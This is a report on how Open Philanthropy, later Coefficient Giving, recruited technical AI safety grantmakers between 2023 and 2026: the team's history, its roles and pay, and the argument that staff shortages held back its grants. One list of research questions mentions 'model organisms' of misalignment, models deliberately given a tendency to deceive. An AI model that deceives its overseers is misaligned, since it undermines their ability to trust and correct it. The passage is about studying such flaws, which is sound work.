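# Open Philanthropy's public recruitment of technical AI safety grantmakers, 2023 to 2026

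## The funder, the team and its hiring rounds

Open Philanthropy is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It supports global health, farm animal welfare and housing policy, among other causes, and is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In autumn 2023 and again in late 2025, its technical AI safety team publicly advertised for grantmakers to help decide which research to fund. Staff argued in the advertisements that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting the team's spending, and that one more good applicant would change how much it spent. To judge these arguments, readers need to know why the team was so small and whom it hired in these rounds.

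### The money and the people who direct it

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in 2017. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the organisation recommends grants, and that Tuna and Moskovitz keep the final say over their money but generally defer to the staff. Other donors have become significant too, accounting for about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, according to its review of that year.

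Grantmakers are the staff who work out which grants to recommend. They look into a possible grant, talk to the researchers who would do the work, write up the case for or against, and follow the project afterwards. Junior grantmakers are called program associates, and senior ones are called program officers. The Technical AI Safety team funds research on AI systems themselves, while the AI Governance and Policy team funds work on laws, company practices and institutions. Both teams are in the Global Catastrophic Risks division, which also includes the biosecurity team and was called "Longtermism" until 2023.

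The team advertised on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The team wanted people who already had considered views on catastrophic risk from AI. Berger pointed out that other funders had neglected such risks for so long that there was no large professional community to hire from, and the readers of these two forums were the closest thing to one. This is probably why the team advertised there, though the posts don't explain the choice. Many of the readers also knew the funder well. One reader, in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, called the funder "the Harvard of EA orgs" and worried that it was drawing talent away from everyone else. Staff replied in the thread that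 only a minority of hires came through referrals or networking, and that anonymised work tests counted for a lot.

### Why the team was so small in 2023

Open Philanthropy had funded technical safety research since 2015, but the program's leadership kept changing. Ajeya Cotra (2023) describes these changes in a footnote to *New roles on my team*. Daniel Dewey ran the program first. Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019, and by 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was managing both of them and half of Asya Bergal's time. In 2021 Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs.

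For a while after that, nobody was in overall charge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and then one of its heads, handled the bigger grants himself, including funding for the research nonprofit Redwood Research. Bergal handled the smaller ones, including a fellowship for PhD students and a request for proposals (a public call for research applications) that Beckstead had started. Later, Karnofsky moved to working on AI risk directly, and Bergal began working full-time on the team that brings new people into the field.

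Cotra had been a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and had written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, before she began making grants in October 2022. Within weeks, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Beckstead had been the fund's chief executive. Its grantees had made plans around money that never came or that they had to return. Open Philanthropy made rescue grants to some of them, and Cotra worked on these full-time for her first months as a grantmaker. She began running what she called "a more normal program area" in late January 2023.

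She was the only person working mainly on it until October 2023, when Max Nadeau joined as her first program associate after some private recruiting earlier that year. Nadeau had researched interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) and organised training programs for people entering AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's profile *Max Nadeau*.

A reader in the thread asked why hiring had started so late. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, gave a different answer for each of the two AI teams. He said the original technical grantmakers had left to do research or similar work themselves. Cotra had started recruiting soon after she took over, but it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants when they could be doing "more thoroughly technical work". He had delayed hiring for his own team because the governance strategy had shifted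 so fast for several years that he thought it risky to take people on for jobs that might disappear. He now considered that a mistake and wished he had begun to expand the team by 2021 at the latest.

Muehlhauser's account of the technical side is plausible. One reader commented on Cotra's LessWrong post that they would definitely apply if they did not think their own safety research should come first. Such reluctance explains why a vacancy is hard to fill, but it explains less about the period after the 2021 departures, when the program had no lead. Neither Muehlhauser nor Cotra mentions a search for one.

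In March 2024, Berger treated the delay as a failing of the whole division and listed "Hiring more aggressively on the GCR side" (global catastrophic risks) among the year's lessons. He thought Open Philanthropy's careful and intense hiring process had served it well in many ways, but that it had hired too slowly on catastrophic risks, so staffing fell far behind the volume of grants. He gave the example of Howie Lempel, a former employee who was managing the division by then. Berger would have missed that Lempel was available if Muehlhauser had not tipped him off. Berger also expected that hiring would skew too junior by default, and he planned to push for senior hires.

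A year later, in its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy added a reason that neither man had given. It conceded that it should have expanded technical safety funding sooner, and blamed the difficulty of making qualified senior hires and its disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants. It also said it had been slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more worthwhile. So the team was small partly because, for some of those years, the organisation was not convinced that technical research deserved much more money, and had little reason to search hard for grantmakers.

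### The 2023 round

Open Philanthropy opened its first big public hiring round for catastrophic risks on 29 September 2023. The announcement (Open Philanthropy, 2023) covered five teams: Technical AI Safety, AI Governance and Policy, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, Capacity Building, and Cause Prioritization, a new group that compared the other areas with one another. There were more than 20 jobs, and candidates could apply for any number of them on one form. The round looked abrupt to some readers. Muehlhauser replied that most of the teams had been hiring for some time, he and Cotra through private rounds, and had merged their efforts because one round was less work to run than several.

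The Technical AI Safety team entered the round with one opening, for a generalist program associate. By 19 October, when Cotra published her post, it had four. She had added an opening for an executive assistant the week before and, a day before posting, openings for a research associate and a grantmaker for one subfield, such as interpretability. Her post served as background for the question-and-answer thread, where six staff members had promised answers between 20 and 23 October. Nadeau, two weeks into the job, posted questions there that he had wanted answered before accepting it, such as what the work would do for a career and whether research outside the AI companies was important enough to fund.

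The original closing date was 9 November. Open Philanthropy moved it to 27 November and kept accepting applications after that, warning that late applicants might get lower priority. It also warned on its job page that it might leave posts empty if nobody met its threshold.

The round seems to have left some roles unfilled. In March 2024, when it was almost over, Berger expected between ten and fifteen hires but named none of them. Two people who joined the AI side that summer may have been hired through it. Open Philanthropy's profile *Qurat Zainab* gives her starting date as June 2024 and a job title that could belong to either AI team. Its profile *Catherine Brewer* gives July 2024, on the governance team. These dates fit a round that ended in spring, but neither profile links its subject to a particular round.

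Technical AI Safety has no publicly confirmed hire from the 2023 round, and a rough calculation suggests that the round brought the team little lasting growth. In October 2023 the team consisted of Cotra and Nadeau. Two years later, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* (2025) described a team of six that had tripled over the past year, which implies about two people in autumn 2024. Cotra had moved to other work by then, so one of the two could have been a newcomer. Even so, the team had advertised four jobs in the 2023 round and was no bigger a year later.

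### A new lead in 2024

Cotra gave up the program during 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched externally for a senior successor with long experience of technical safety research. The search failed, and late in the year Peter Favaloro, who had overseen cause prioritization in the same division, took over. He trained in economics and had worked at the investment firm Bridgewater, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Peter Favaloro*. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, another economist from the organisation's cause prioritization staff, has since joined the team and is now also a program director, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*. The team therefore gained the senior people Berger wanted mostly through internal transfers.

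In a comment on the EA Forum, Favaloro agreed with a critic that a staff shortage had held back the team's grantmaking for a year or two, and he attributed the shortage partly to the difficulty of hiring technical grantmakers. One technical grantmaker, Jake Mendel, joined in November 2024. Open Philanthropy's profile *Jake Mendel* says he came from the safety research group Apollo Research, where he had worked on interpretability. He received his offer in autumn 2024, months after Berger had described the 2023 round as nearly finished, so he presumably came through a separate search.

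Cotra stayed on as a senior adviser and helped with strategy for the AI grants in 2025. She has since left for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, where she works on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Both METR's staff page *Ajeya Cotra* and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed her, describe her as leading the technical program in 2024, but her own account shows she had been running it since the start of 2023.

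### The late-2025 round

The second public call for technical grantmakers came about a year after Favaloro took over. It began with a short notice on LessWrong, in which Open Philanthropy (2025) invited applications at every level of seniority by 24 November. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving midway through the round. The notice used the old name, and Coefficient Giving's full posting, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), used the new one. A longer appeal by Mendel (2025), *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, used both in its first sentence. Mendel wrote that the team hoped to hire three or four grantmakers and doubted that it would find enough. He also gave a later closing date, 1 December.

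A round for up to four senior generalists across the division ran at the same time. One of the jobs was chief of staff for Technical AI Safety, working with Favaloro on strategy and the team's growth. It required no technical background.

Coefficient Giving planned to send out a work test in December, hold interviews in late January and early February, and make offers in February 2026. But two grantmakers started in January 2026, according to its profiles *Matt MacDermott* and *Aidan Ewart*. MacDermott joined as an associate program officer after a doctorate in computer science and a research post at the safety nonprofit LawZero. Ewart, who had been a research fellow at Anthropic and an undergraduate at Bristol, joined as a senior program associate. Their job titles match two of the three advertised grades, so the team either hired them ahead of schedule or found them by another route.

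Erin Robertson fits the timetable better. She joined in May 2026 as an associate program officer, having founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a charity that trains people for AI safety work, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Erin Robertson*. The team reached the lower end of its target if all three came from the round, but fell well short if only Robertson did, and it is unclear from the profiles which happened. The clearest case is the chief of staff, Ben Bateman, who took exactly the advertised job in May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Ben Bateman*. He had previously run operations at a biosecurity nonprofit and, before that, spent six years at GiveWell.

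The team also takes people on through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. MATS now offers a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers under Mendel, Nadeau, Bateman and an operations colleague, Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows will have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team would.

### The spring 2026 round

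In spring 2026 the division recruited again, for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists, with a deadline of 17 May. Coefficient Giving (2026) listed five teams: AI Governance and Policy, Short Timelines Special Projects, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, Capacity Building, and the division's own executive team. Technical AI Safety was not on the list, so this was not a third call from the technical team, though the publicity could give that impression because it referred broadly to AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a companion post on the EA Forum, invited readers to apply to "the AI teams at Coefficient Giving".

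Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the omission. The technical team had just finished its own round, with Robertson and Bateman starting in the month that applications closed, which may explain the omission. The full posting, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), is now labelled "closed" and lists no hires. Coefficient Giving's forum updates show that later in the year it was advertising several openings for recruiters to find candidates and manage hiring rounds.

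## What the jobs involved and whom the team wanted

### What grantmakers do

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) says it is a common misconception that grantmakers simply read a pile of applications and accept or reject each one. Hazell had just left Open Philanthropy's governance team after two and a half years, but the technical staff describe their work in much the same way.

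In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker investigates proposals that others send in. The grantmaker can still reshape a project, for example by asking for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, or by making the second half of the money depend on milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts from a gap in the field and might write up a project to fill it and look for a founder, or persuade an existing grantee to take the work on. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and introducing people who might work together.

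The line between active and passive grantmaking is blurry. A request for proposals brings in applications for the grantmaker to judge, but someone first has to decide what research the funder wants. Hazell counts designing such a request as active grantmaking, while MATS, describing its fellowship with the technical team, lists drafting a section of one as passive.

Grantmakers choose which research projects get money and leave the research to others, though they need opinions about research to choose well. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel wrote that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing requests for proposals, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. He still read papers and argued about AI safety at conferences, but he did not expect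 to put his name on a paper in the foreseeable future. On large grants he often worked with a generalist, who checked things like whether the organisation had a healthy board while he judged the research.

### From first contact to follow-up

In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Chris Bakerlee, who works on the biosecurity team in the same division, describes one grant from its beginning. ERA, which runs research fellowships, proposed to him a new fellowship on the overlap between AI and biosecurity. ERA believed a severe shortage of skilled people was holding back research in this area.

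According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator who finds a possible grantee usually talks to them and then writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether to investigate the idea further. Some teams skip this step, especially for renewals and proposals from open calls.

The next step is the investigation, which Coefficient Giving describes as a practical research project on the question "Should this project be funded, and at what level?" Bakerlee tested ERA's assumptions, asked colleagues about its track record and thought through how the fellowship might help or do harm. He also suggested changes to its structure. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and a complex one can take six months. Trevor Levin, a governance grantmaker, tries to save time by asking early what evidence would be most likely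 to change his view. If a proposal in an unfamiliar area looks weak but the right expert's support would change his mind, he tries to arrange a fifteen-minute call with that expert.

An investigator who still favours the grant sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. The write-up matters a great deal because, as Hazell points out, a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months in a subfield can look far from obvious to a chief executive with many other things to decide.

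Once the leaders agree, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which carries out legal checks. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this stage are paid. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. ERA's fellowship went from proposal to grant in just under two months. For most grants, the investigator then asks the grantee for an update about every six months, and investigates again if the grantee is eligible for renewal.

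Active grantmaking can be much quicker than this. Bakerlee once asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event, and heard about a master's graduate in Europe. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several months of support so the graduate could leave a job and move into biosecurity.

### The four openings of 2023

Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* that, as of October 2023, the technical team had been too busy to invite open applications or meet academics who might take up safety research. Open Philanthropy wanted a generalist program associate to help build and then run this side of the program. The associate would design application forms, evaluate the applications, look for grantees among safety researchers and manage relations with them afterwards.

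The subfield specialist would do similar work in one area. Open Philanthropy suggested interpretability, theoretical alignment research, or adversarial attacks and defences (finding the rare situations where an AI system fails and guarding against them). Candidates could propose another area if they could argue that research in it might reduce catastrophic risk.

The research associate would concentrate on what the team should fund and why. The associate would read the academic literature, ask researchers which projects they wished existed, draft the team's position on whole research areas and rank research groups by how much they were likely to reduce risk. The job overlapped with the generalist's, and Open Philanthropy was open to candidates who leaned strongly towards either role.

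Cotra listed some of the questions that new staff would help to settle:

- How can the team tell whether an interpretability technique is promising, and on what practical tasks should researchers test it?
- What would an ideal "model organism" of misalignment look like? This is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it.
- By what route would research on adversarial attacks and defences reduce the risk from AI, and what is the most exciting version of it?
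- Does the older work on "assistance games", in which an AI system is unsure what people want and has to learn it from them, suggest any experiments that would help with language models?

She wrote that better answers could change which areas the team backed heavily and what it pitched to researchers. Funding already depended on the second question. In the Open Philanthropy question-and-answer thread, a staff member, presumably Cotra, expected well over half the value of the projects funded in 2023 to come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of misalignment.

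The fourth opening, for an executive assistant, required much less technical knowledge. Open Philanthropy later listed what seems to be the same job as "Program Operations Associate". This person would build databases, track each grant and manage a lot of email, so that the team could make more grants with the same number of grantmakers.

### The three grades of 2025

In late 2025 the team advertised for grantmakers at three grades and no longer had a separate research post. Coefficient Giving described the grades as follows, with starting pay rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

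| Grade | Usual experience in technical AI safety | Alternative route | Tasks added at this grade | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | 0.5 to 2 years | None given | None beyond the shared grantmaking work | $126,000 to $171,000 |
| Associate Program Officer | 2 to 4 years | 0.5 to 2 years, plus at least 3 years of other professional work | Develop strategy in particular areas, create grant opportunities, look after the largest grantees | $172,000 to $234,000 |
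| Senior Program Officer | 5 years or more | At least 2 years, plus at least 6 years of other professional work | Take charge of a significant share of strategy and budget, manage other grantmakers, run large projects, build relationships with the field's leaders | $212,000 to $287,000 |

Coefficient Giving defined experience as any period in which a candidate had spent a significant fraction of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety. A research master's degree on alignment or a mentorship program qualified.

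It also listed seven qualities: familiarity with AI safety, technical literacy, good judgment, high productivity, clear communication, high agency and experience of technical safety research. Technical literacy meant being able to judge whether a proposal was feasible, new and likely to contribute to its area. High agency meant completing a large, ill-defined project, even when that took unusual or tedious work. Published safety research was useful, particularly for the senior grades, but not essential.

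Mendel's appeal made research ability sound more important than the job description did. He wrote that the team wanted people who could succeed in a research career, and that it helped if they already knew the field and the people in it. The two descriptions are compatible, since a person can have research ability without publications, but someone who read only the job description might have underestimated how much that ability counted. The team did not always hire researchers, though. Robertson, who joined in 2026, had previously run a training charity.

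Much of the description stayed nearly the same over two years. Both times the team wanted people who knew the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, could explain why a line of research might or might not reduce it, and had a sense of when a grant needed more checking. It preferred the San Francisco Bay Area both times but accepted remote candidates.

The jobs changed most in seniority and in the technical skill they required. In 2023 Open Philanthropy set no minimum years of experience for the technical jobs, and the generalist and the research associate were both to report to Cotra. By 2025 a senior recruit could control part of the budget and manage other grantmakers. In 2023 a generalist only had to be comfortable in technical conversations, while the research associate had to read technical papers and pick out what mattered. By 2025 most of the research associate's work had become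 part of the grantmaker's job. Every grantmaker had to assess the technical merits of proposals, and Coefficient Giving expected to rely on grantmakers' views about entire research agendas.

Outsiders still found it hard to tell how senior a candidate had to be. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander said he had understood from Hazell that the funder wanted people with six or more years of experience, and objected that if it did, it should say so in its advertisements. Muehlhauser replied that generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university, and named four such hires on his governance team. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell agreed that grantmakers need not be senior, though he and Muehlhauser both thought experienced people were scarcer because somebody has to manage the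 juniors.

### Selection and pay

In 2023 Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect several paid work tests as well as interviews. Staff said in the question-and-answer thread that the process often took two to three months, and that candidates complained most about getting no personal feedback unless they reached the final stage.

For the 2025 round, Coefficient Giving asked for a form and CV, and planned a single paid work test of six to eight hours before the interviews. This was less testing than before, but the wait from the November deadline to the February offers was about as long, and applicants still got no feedback in the early stages. Coefficient Giving warned that it might use AI to help with the first screening, though a person would review every application. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun offering $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire.

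In an email to applicants rejected in the spring 2026 round, Coefficient Giving wrote that stronger candidates had proposed important and neglected projects and had reasoned carefully under uncertainty in a short assignment. A commenter posted the email under Muehlhauser's appeal. The technical team was not part of that round, so its test may have been different.

Pay had caused an argument in 2023. Open Philanthropy offered generalists and research associates about $149,000 to $189,000 in the Bay Area, including a retirement contribution, and specialists $189,000. One reader, who had applied for a job there, thought this was low. Safety researchers at nonprofits earned up to about $400,000 by the reader's estimate, and the Bay Area's transit police could earn $203,000.

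Staff said they wanted pay to be neither the main reason to join nor the main reason to leave. They aimed for the 75th percentile of pay for comparable jobs in a survey of large foundations, and did not try to match finance or technology companies. But they agreed that many of the people they wanted could work as safety researchers at nonprofits instead. They had already raised the advertised pay moderately, and they promised a new pay scale for technical safety jobs.

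The 2025 ranges included extra pay for a strong technical background, possibly because of that promise, but they were not clearly higher than before. A senior program associate with such a background in the Bay Area could expect about $171,000, whereas a specialist with the same title would have started on $189,000 two years earlier. The titles may not be equivalent, because someone with a few years in the field could now enter a grade higher and earn up to $234,000. Coefficient Giving also said it might pay exceptional candidates significantly more.

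### What staff disliked about the job

Hazell thought that people who care about AI safety often love studying a particular question in depth, and that grantmaking gives them little chance to do so. A grantmaker covers a broad area and has to defer to others on much of it. Mendel was happier with this aspect of the job because he got much of the same satisfaction from high-level discussions with researchers, though he too had little time for low-level technical detail. A governance grantmaker who wrote about the job during the late-2025 round added that it was hard to keep up with new research, so one's views could become outdated.

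Grantmakers' work is also less visible than researchers', who have papers to show, and their peers may never learn who was behind a good grant. That makes the next career step less obvious, and the governance grantmaker could see no well-defined path other than promotion within the organisation. One of the staff in the 2023 thread had a better experience and thought the work had been more useful than graduate school or an engineering job at an AI company would have been, but agreed that a grantmaker's career is "roll your own".

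It can take years to learn whether a funded project reduced any risk, and even the most promising projects depend on many later steps. Mendel took encouragement from earlier signs, such as meeting people at conferences who would not have been there without his grants.

Several staff found that control over money complicated their social lives. The governance grantmaker described going on what seemed like a friendly walk, then realising that the other person was making a pitch. Hazell met fewer dishonest applicants than he had feared, but he disliked turning people down, especially when the proposal might have been good enough and the team had no time for it. Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create a conflict. This protects its decisions but probably doesn't make social situations much less awkward.

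The governance grantmaker also complained that Open Philanthropy moved slowly compared with most AI safety organisations. Senior staff had to sign off on grants and were very short of time, so junior grantmakers spent longer on each investigation to spare them follow-up questions. Low-risk technical grants had already become much faster by then. In May 2026 the grantmaker added a note that the complaint was no longer accurate, without explaining why. In its job posting that spring, Coefficient Giving said it had started an internal project to help existing staff work with more speed and urgency.

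## The argument that too few grantmakers held back spending

Nobody on the team set this argument out formally, but staff made the same case in several posts between 2023 and 2026. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Money is available for more technical safety grants.
2. More possible grants would clear the funding bar (the expected value per dollar that a grant must reach) than the staff can investigate.
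3. Staff time is what stops the team from making those grants.
4. So more staff would mean more grants, and better ones, because staff could look harder at each.

The third premise is easy to confuse with the fact that everyone was busy. An overworked team can spend little for other reasons, such as leaders' doubts or slow approvals. In that case, new grantmakers would raise spending by less than the argument implies.

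### The evidence from 2023

In September 2023, shortly before the hiring round opened, Cotra responded to forum discussion that money for AI safety had become scarce. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it, but that much of her time had gone to the FTX rescue grants and then to renewals and referrals from existing advisers. She had chosen not to open a call for applications because she could not have kept up with them.

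She also said that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new organisations with young founders because, in its experience, they often ran into complications that academic projects did not. Senior staff had not had time to agree a policy on such grants, so she had to think each one through from scratch. More staff would have helped with that, but Open Philanthropy would still have been somewhat cautious.

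A month later, in *New roles on my team*, she estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. With more people for evaluation, research and operations, she thought the total "could pretty readily double or more". She gave no calculation for this, but she did describe what a well-staffed team would be able to do in its field:

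- keep up real relationships with the most promising 5 to 30% of grantees, potential grantees and other important people, such as safety researchers at AI companies;
- hear about most of the plausible new grantees, through application forms or strong referral networks;
- give a large share of them enough thought to make an explicit decision about whether to fund them and how much;
- look back at what came out of large grants.

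Cotra wrote that her team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage". The capacity-building team had eight people at the time, and the biosecurity and governance teams had five each. She guessed that technical safety might also have more potential grantees than the other fields, because many technical people had recently become interested in it.

Her test is better evidence that a team spends badly than that it spends too little, because a team that never looks back at its grants could still be spending enough.

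Other staff described good proposals going unfunded. The September 2023 hiring announcement mentioned "potentially promising opportunities" that teams had turned down because they had no time to investigate them. Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's question-and-answer thread that his governance team was doing this constantly. In 2026, Hazell recalled "plausibly-above-the-bar" proposals that the same team had rejected or left waiting for the same reason. These qualifiers are unavoidable because nobody can know whether a proposal clears the bar without investigating it. The second premise therefore rests on grantmakers' impressions of proposals they did not investigate. Those impressions have some value because grantmakers read proposals for a living, but these grantmakers were also trying to recruit.

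The first premise was weaker in 2023 than it later became. The announcement said that less capital was available for catastrophic risks than a year earlier, while interest in AI had produced more opportunities. By March 2026, this had changed. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Good Ventures was eager to speed up its giving. That spring, Coefficient Giving told applicants that its biggest bottleneck was "people, not funding".

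### What an investigation is worth

A footnote in the 2023 announcement used an example to show the dollar value of a grantmaker's judgment. In its example, a funder is about to make a $200,000 grant that it thinks is roughly as good as its "last dollar", meaning the least valuable spending it would still choose to make. A grantmaker investigates and correctly finds that the project is worth roughly nothing. The funder can then spend the $200,000 on something that really is as good as its last dollar. This leaves it as well off as if it had made the worthless grant and then received a $200,000 donation.

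Stopping a $200,000 project that is half as good as the last dollar is worth $100,000. If a grantmaker finds a $200,000 project three times as good as the last dollar, and the funder would otherwise have spent the money at the margin, the gain is equivalent to a $400,000 donation. Finding excellent projects can therefore be worth more than blocking useless ones, which helps explain why staff put so much weight on active grantmaking.

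Open Philanthropy thought grantmaking on its catastrophic-risk teams likely had a higher financial return than most "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), though it had not done a quantitative analysis. It also guessed that with more hours of work, its teams could better allocate tens of millions of dollars.

The footnote's argument depends on someone finding a good use for the $200,000. If grantmakers are so scarce that money goes unspent, the $200,000 will go unspent too, and its value will depend on what the funder can do with it later. An hour spent blocking a weak grant may then be worth less than an hour spent finding a strong one. So the example is a good argument for careful judgment when money is tight, as it was in 2023, but a weaker one when only staff time is scarce.

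### Spending and headcount

By late 2025 the team was spending far more, and Coefficient Giving still described itself as regularly short of technical grantmakers. It listed five things that more of them might allow:

- updating and reopening its request for proposals, perhaps permanently;
- seeking out and creating more new grants;
- working more closely with the largest grantees;
- writing more in public about the research it wanted;
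- investigating more of the promising proposals it received, "instead of having to aggressively triage".

The published figures allow a rough comparison over time.

| Period | Technical safety grants | Grantmakers | Whole team | Grants per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-October 2023 | About $25 million | 1 until October | 1 until October | About $25 million |
| 2024 | $40 million, later given as $46 million | No clear count | About 2 in autumn | Unknown |
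| 2025 | Over $140 million expected, later given as $157 million | 3 | 6 | About $47 million to $52 million |

The totals for 2024 vary even more than the table shows, because *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives a total of roughly $50 million. The differences may come from when a grant is counted or which grants are called technical.

Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, with no fall in average impact per dollar. The first two claims fit the published figures, with spending up 3.5-fold on the numbers he used and 3.4-fold on the later ones. Spending per team member changed little, from about $23 million in 2024 to $26 million in 2025 on the later figures. The claim about impact is the team's own judgment, and most of these grants were too recent for anyone to check it.

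Spending per grantmaker, however, rose between 2023 and 2025. Cotra was moving money at a rate of about $31 million a year in 2023, so three grantmakers working at her pace would have moved about $94 million a year. The team moved $157 million in 2025. Some of the difference probably came from the team's other staff, since Cotra had to do her own operations and hiring. But the team also made more than 200 grants that year, an average of at least 67 per grantmaker, or more than one a week. They could hardly have done that if each grant had taken as much of their time as Cotra's did.

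Other things changed along with the headcount. Early in 2025 the team published a broad request for proposals covering the research it most wanted. Coefficient Giving attributes much of the growth to this request, and says it changed its approval process for the request so the team could move faster. Better AI systems had also made it easier to run useful experiments, and the organisation had come to think more highly of technical research. That change of mind could have caused both the hiring and the spending, so the two could have risen together even if neither had much effect on the other.

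The request for proposals is only partly a rival explanation, though. Cotra had avoided a broad open call in 2023 because she had no one to read the applications. A larger team could write one and handle the applications, so the request was one way extra staff led to extra grants. The new approval process is harder to credit to hiring, since leaders could have introduced it for a team of any size.

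In a footnote to *New roles on my team*, Cotra noted that the program spent considerably more in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though fewer people were working on it than between 2015 and 2021. A shortage of grantmakers therefore cannot explain the program's spending over the whole decade. Cotra didn't explain the increase, but the field had grown and there were more research groups to fund. Most of her own grants went to groups that had not existed before 2021 or to projects that had only recently become feasible.

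### Whether enough good grants existed

Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the team. But before the 2025 request for proposals came out, Favaloro also said that when the team looked for technical grants it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones it found. If that was right, the second premise was doubtful at the time, because new staff would have found few excellent applications waiting for them.

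The best reply is that researchers rarely write detailed proposals for a funder that isn't inviting them. Once the team described what it wanted, it found enough grants to spend more than three times as much in a year. This suggests that there were plenty of potential grants in 2023 and 2024 but few that were ready to fund, and that getting them ready took staff time. The increase in spending doesn't show how good the new grants were, and some funded research that would have been impractical two years earlier.

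Outside observers also saw gaps, but blamed only some of them on staffing. In late 2024, Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures was probably underfunding technical safety nonprofits, partly because Open Philanthropy had found it hard to hire in the area. He had just advised on grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and ended up giving more than $19 million. He thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss small new organisations and grants that needed a quick answer.

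Hiring more grantmakers would not have removed the other causes Todd gave. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including organisations in the rationality community, which runs LessWrong, and research on whether digital minds can suffer. Open Philanthropy had also judged most work on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, to be below its bar. Todd estimated that groups in the neglected categories faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in the fund's round.

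Scott Alexander questioned this argument in May 2026, in the comments on Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants. Muehlhauser had written that when the funder hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sat in an account for another year. Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell. About a year and a half earlier, Todd had listed the last four as promising places to give. Alexander added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works, and whether the smaller fund should be doing it at all if it takes much more care than that.

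Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, so money from elsewhere is worth more to it.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
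- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

A lack of staff explains underfunding when a grantee has new plans or is waiting in the queue, but not when an organisation wants other donors or a project falls below the funding bar. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was, so his answer doesn't show how much of the underfunding more grantmakers would fix. He added that some groups might already have won large grants that Alexander had not heard about, and another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

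His answer about the smaller fund changed the argument more. He expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more time and knowledge than responding to applications. He could therefore accept that part-time grantmakers do useful work for established groups and still need full-time staff to create new ones. But this claim is narrower than his original one, because giving unspent money to established groups would take comparatively little work, provided they meet the standard for funding.

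### Investigators and approvers

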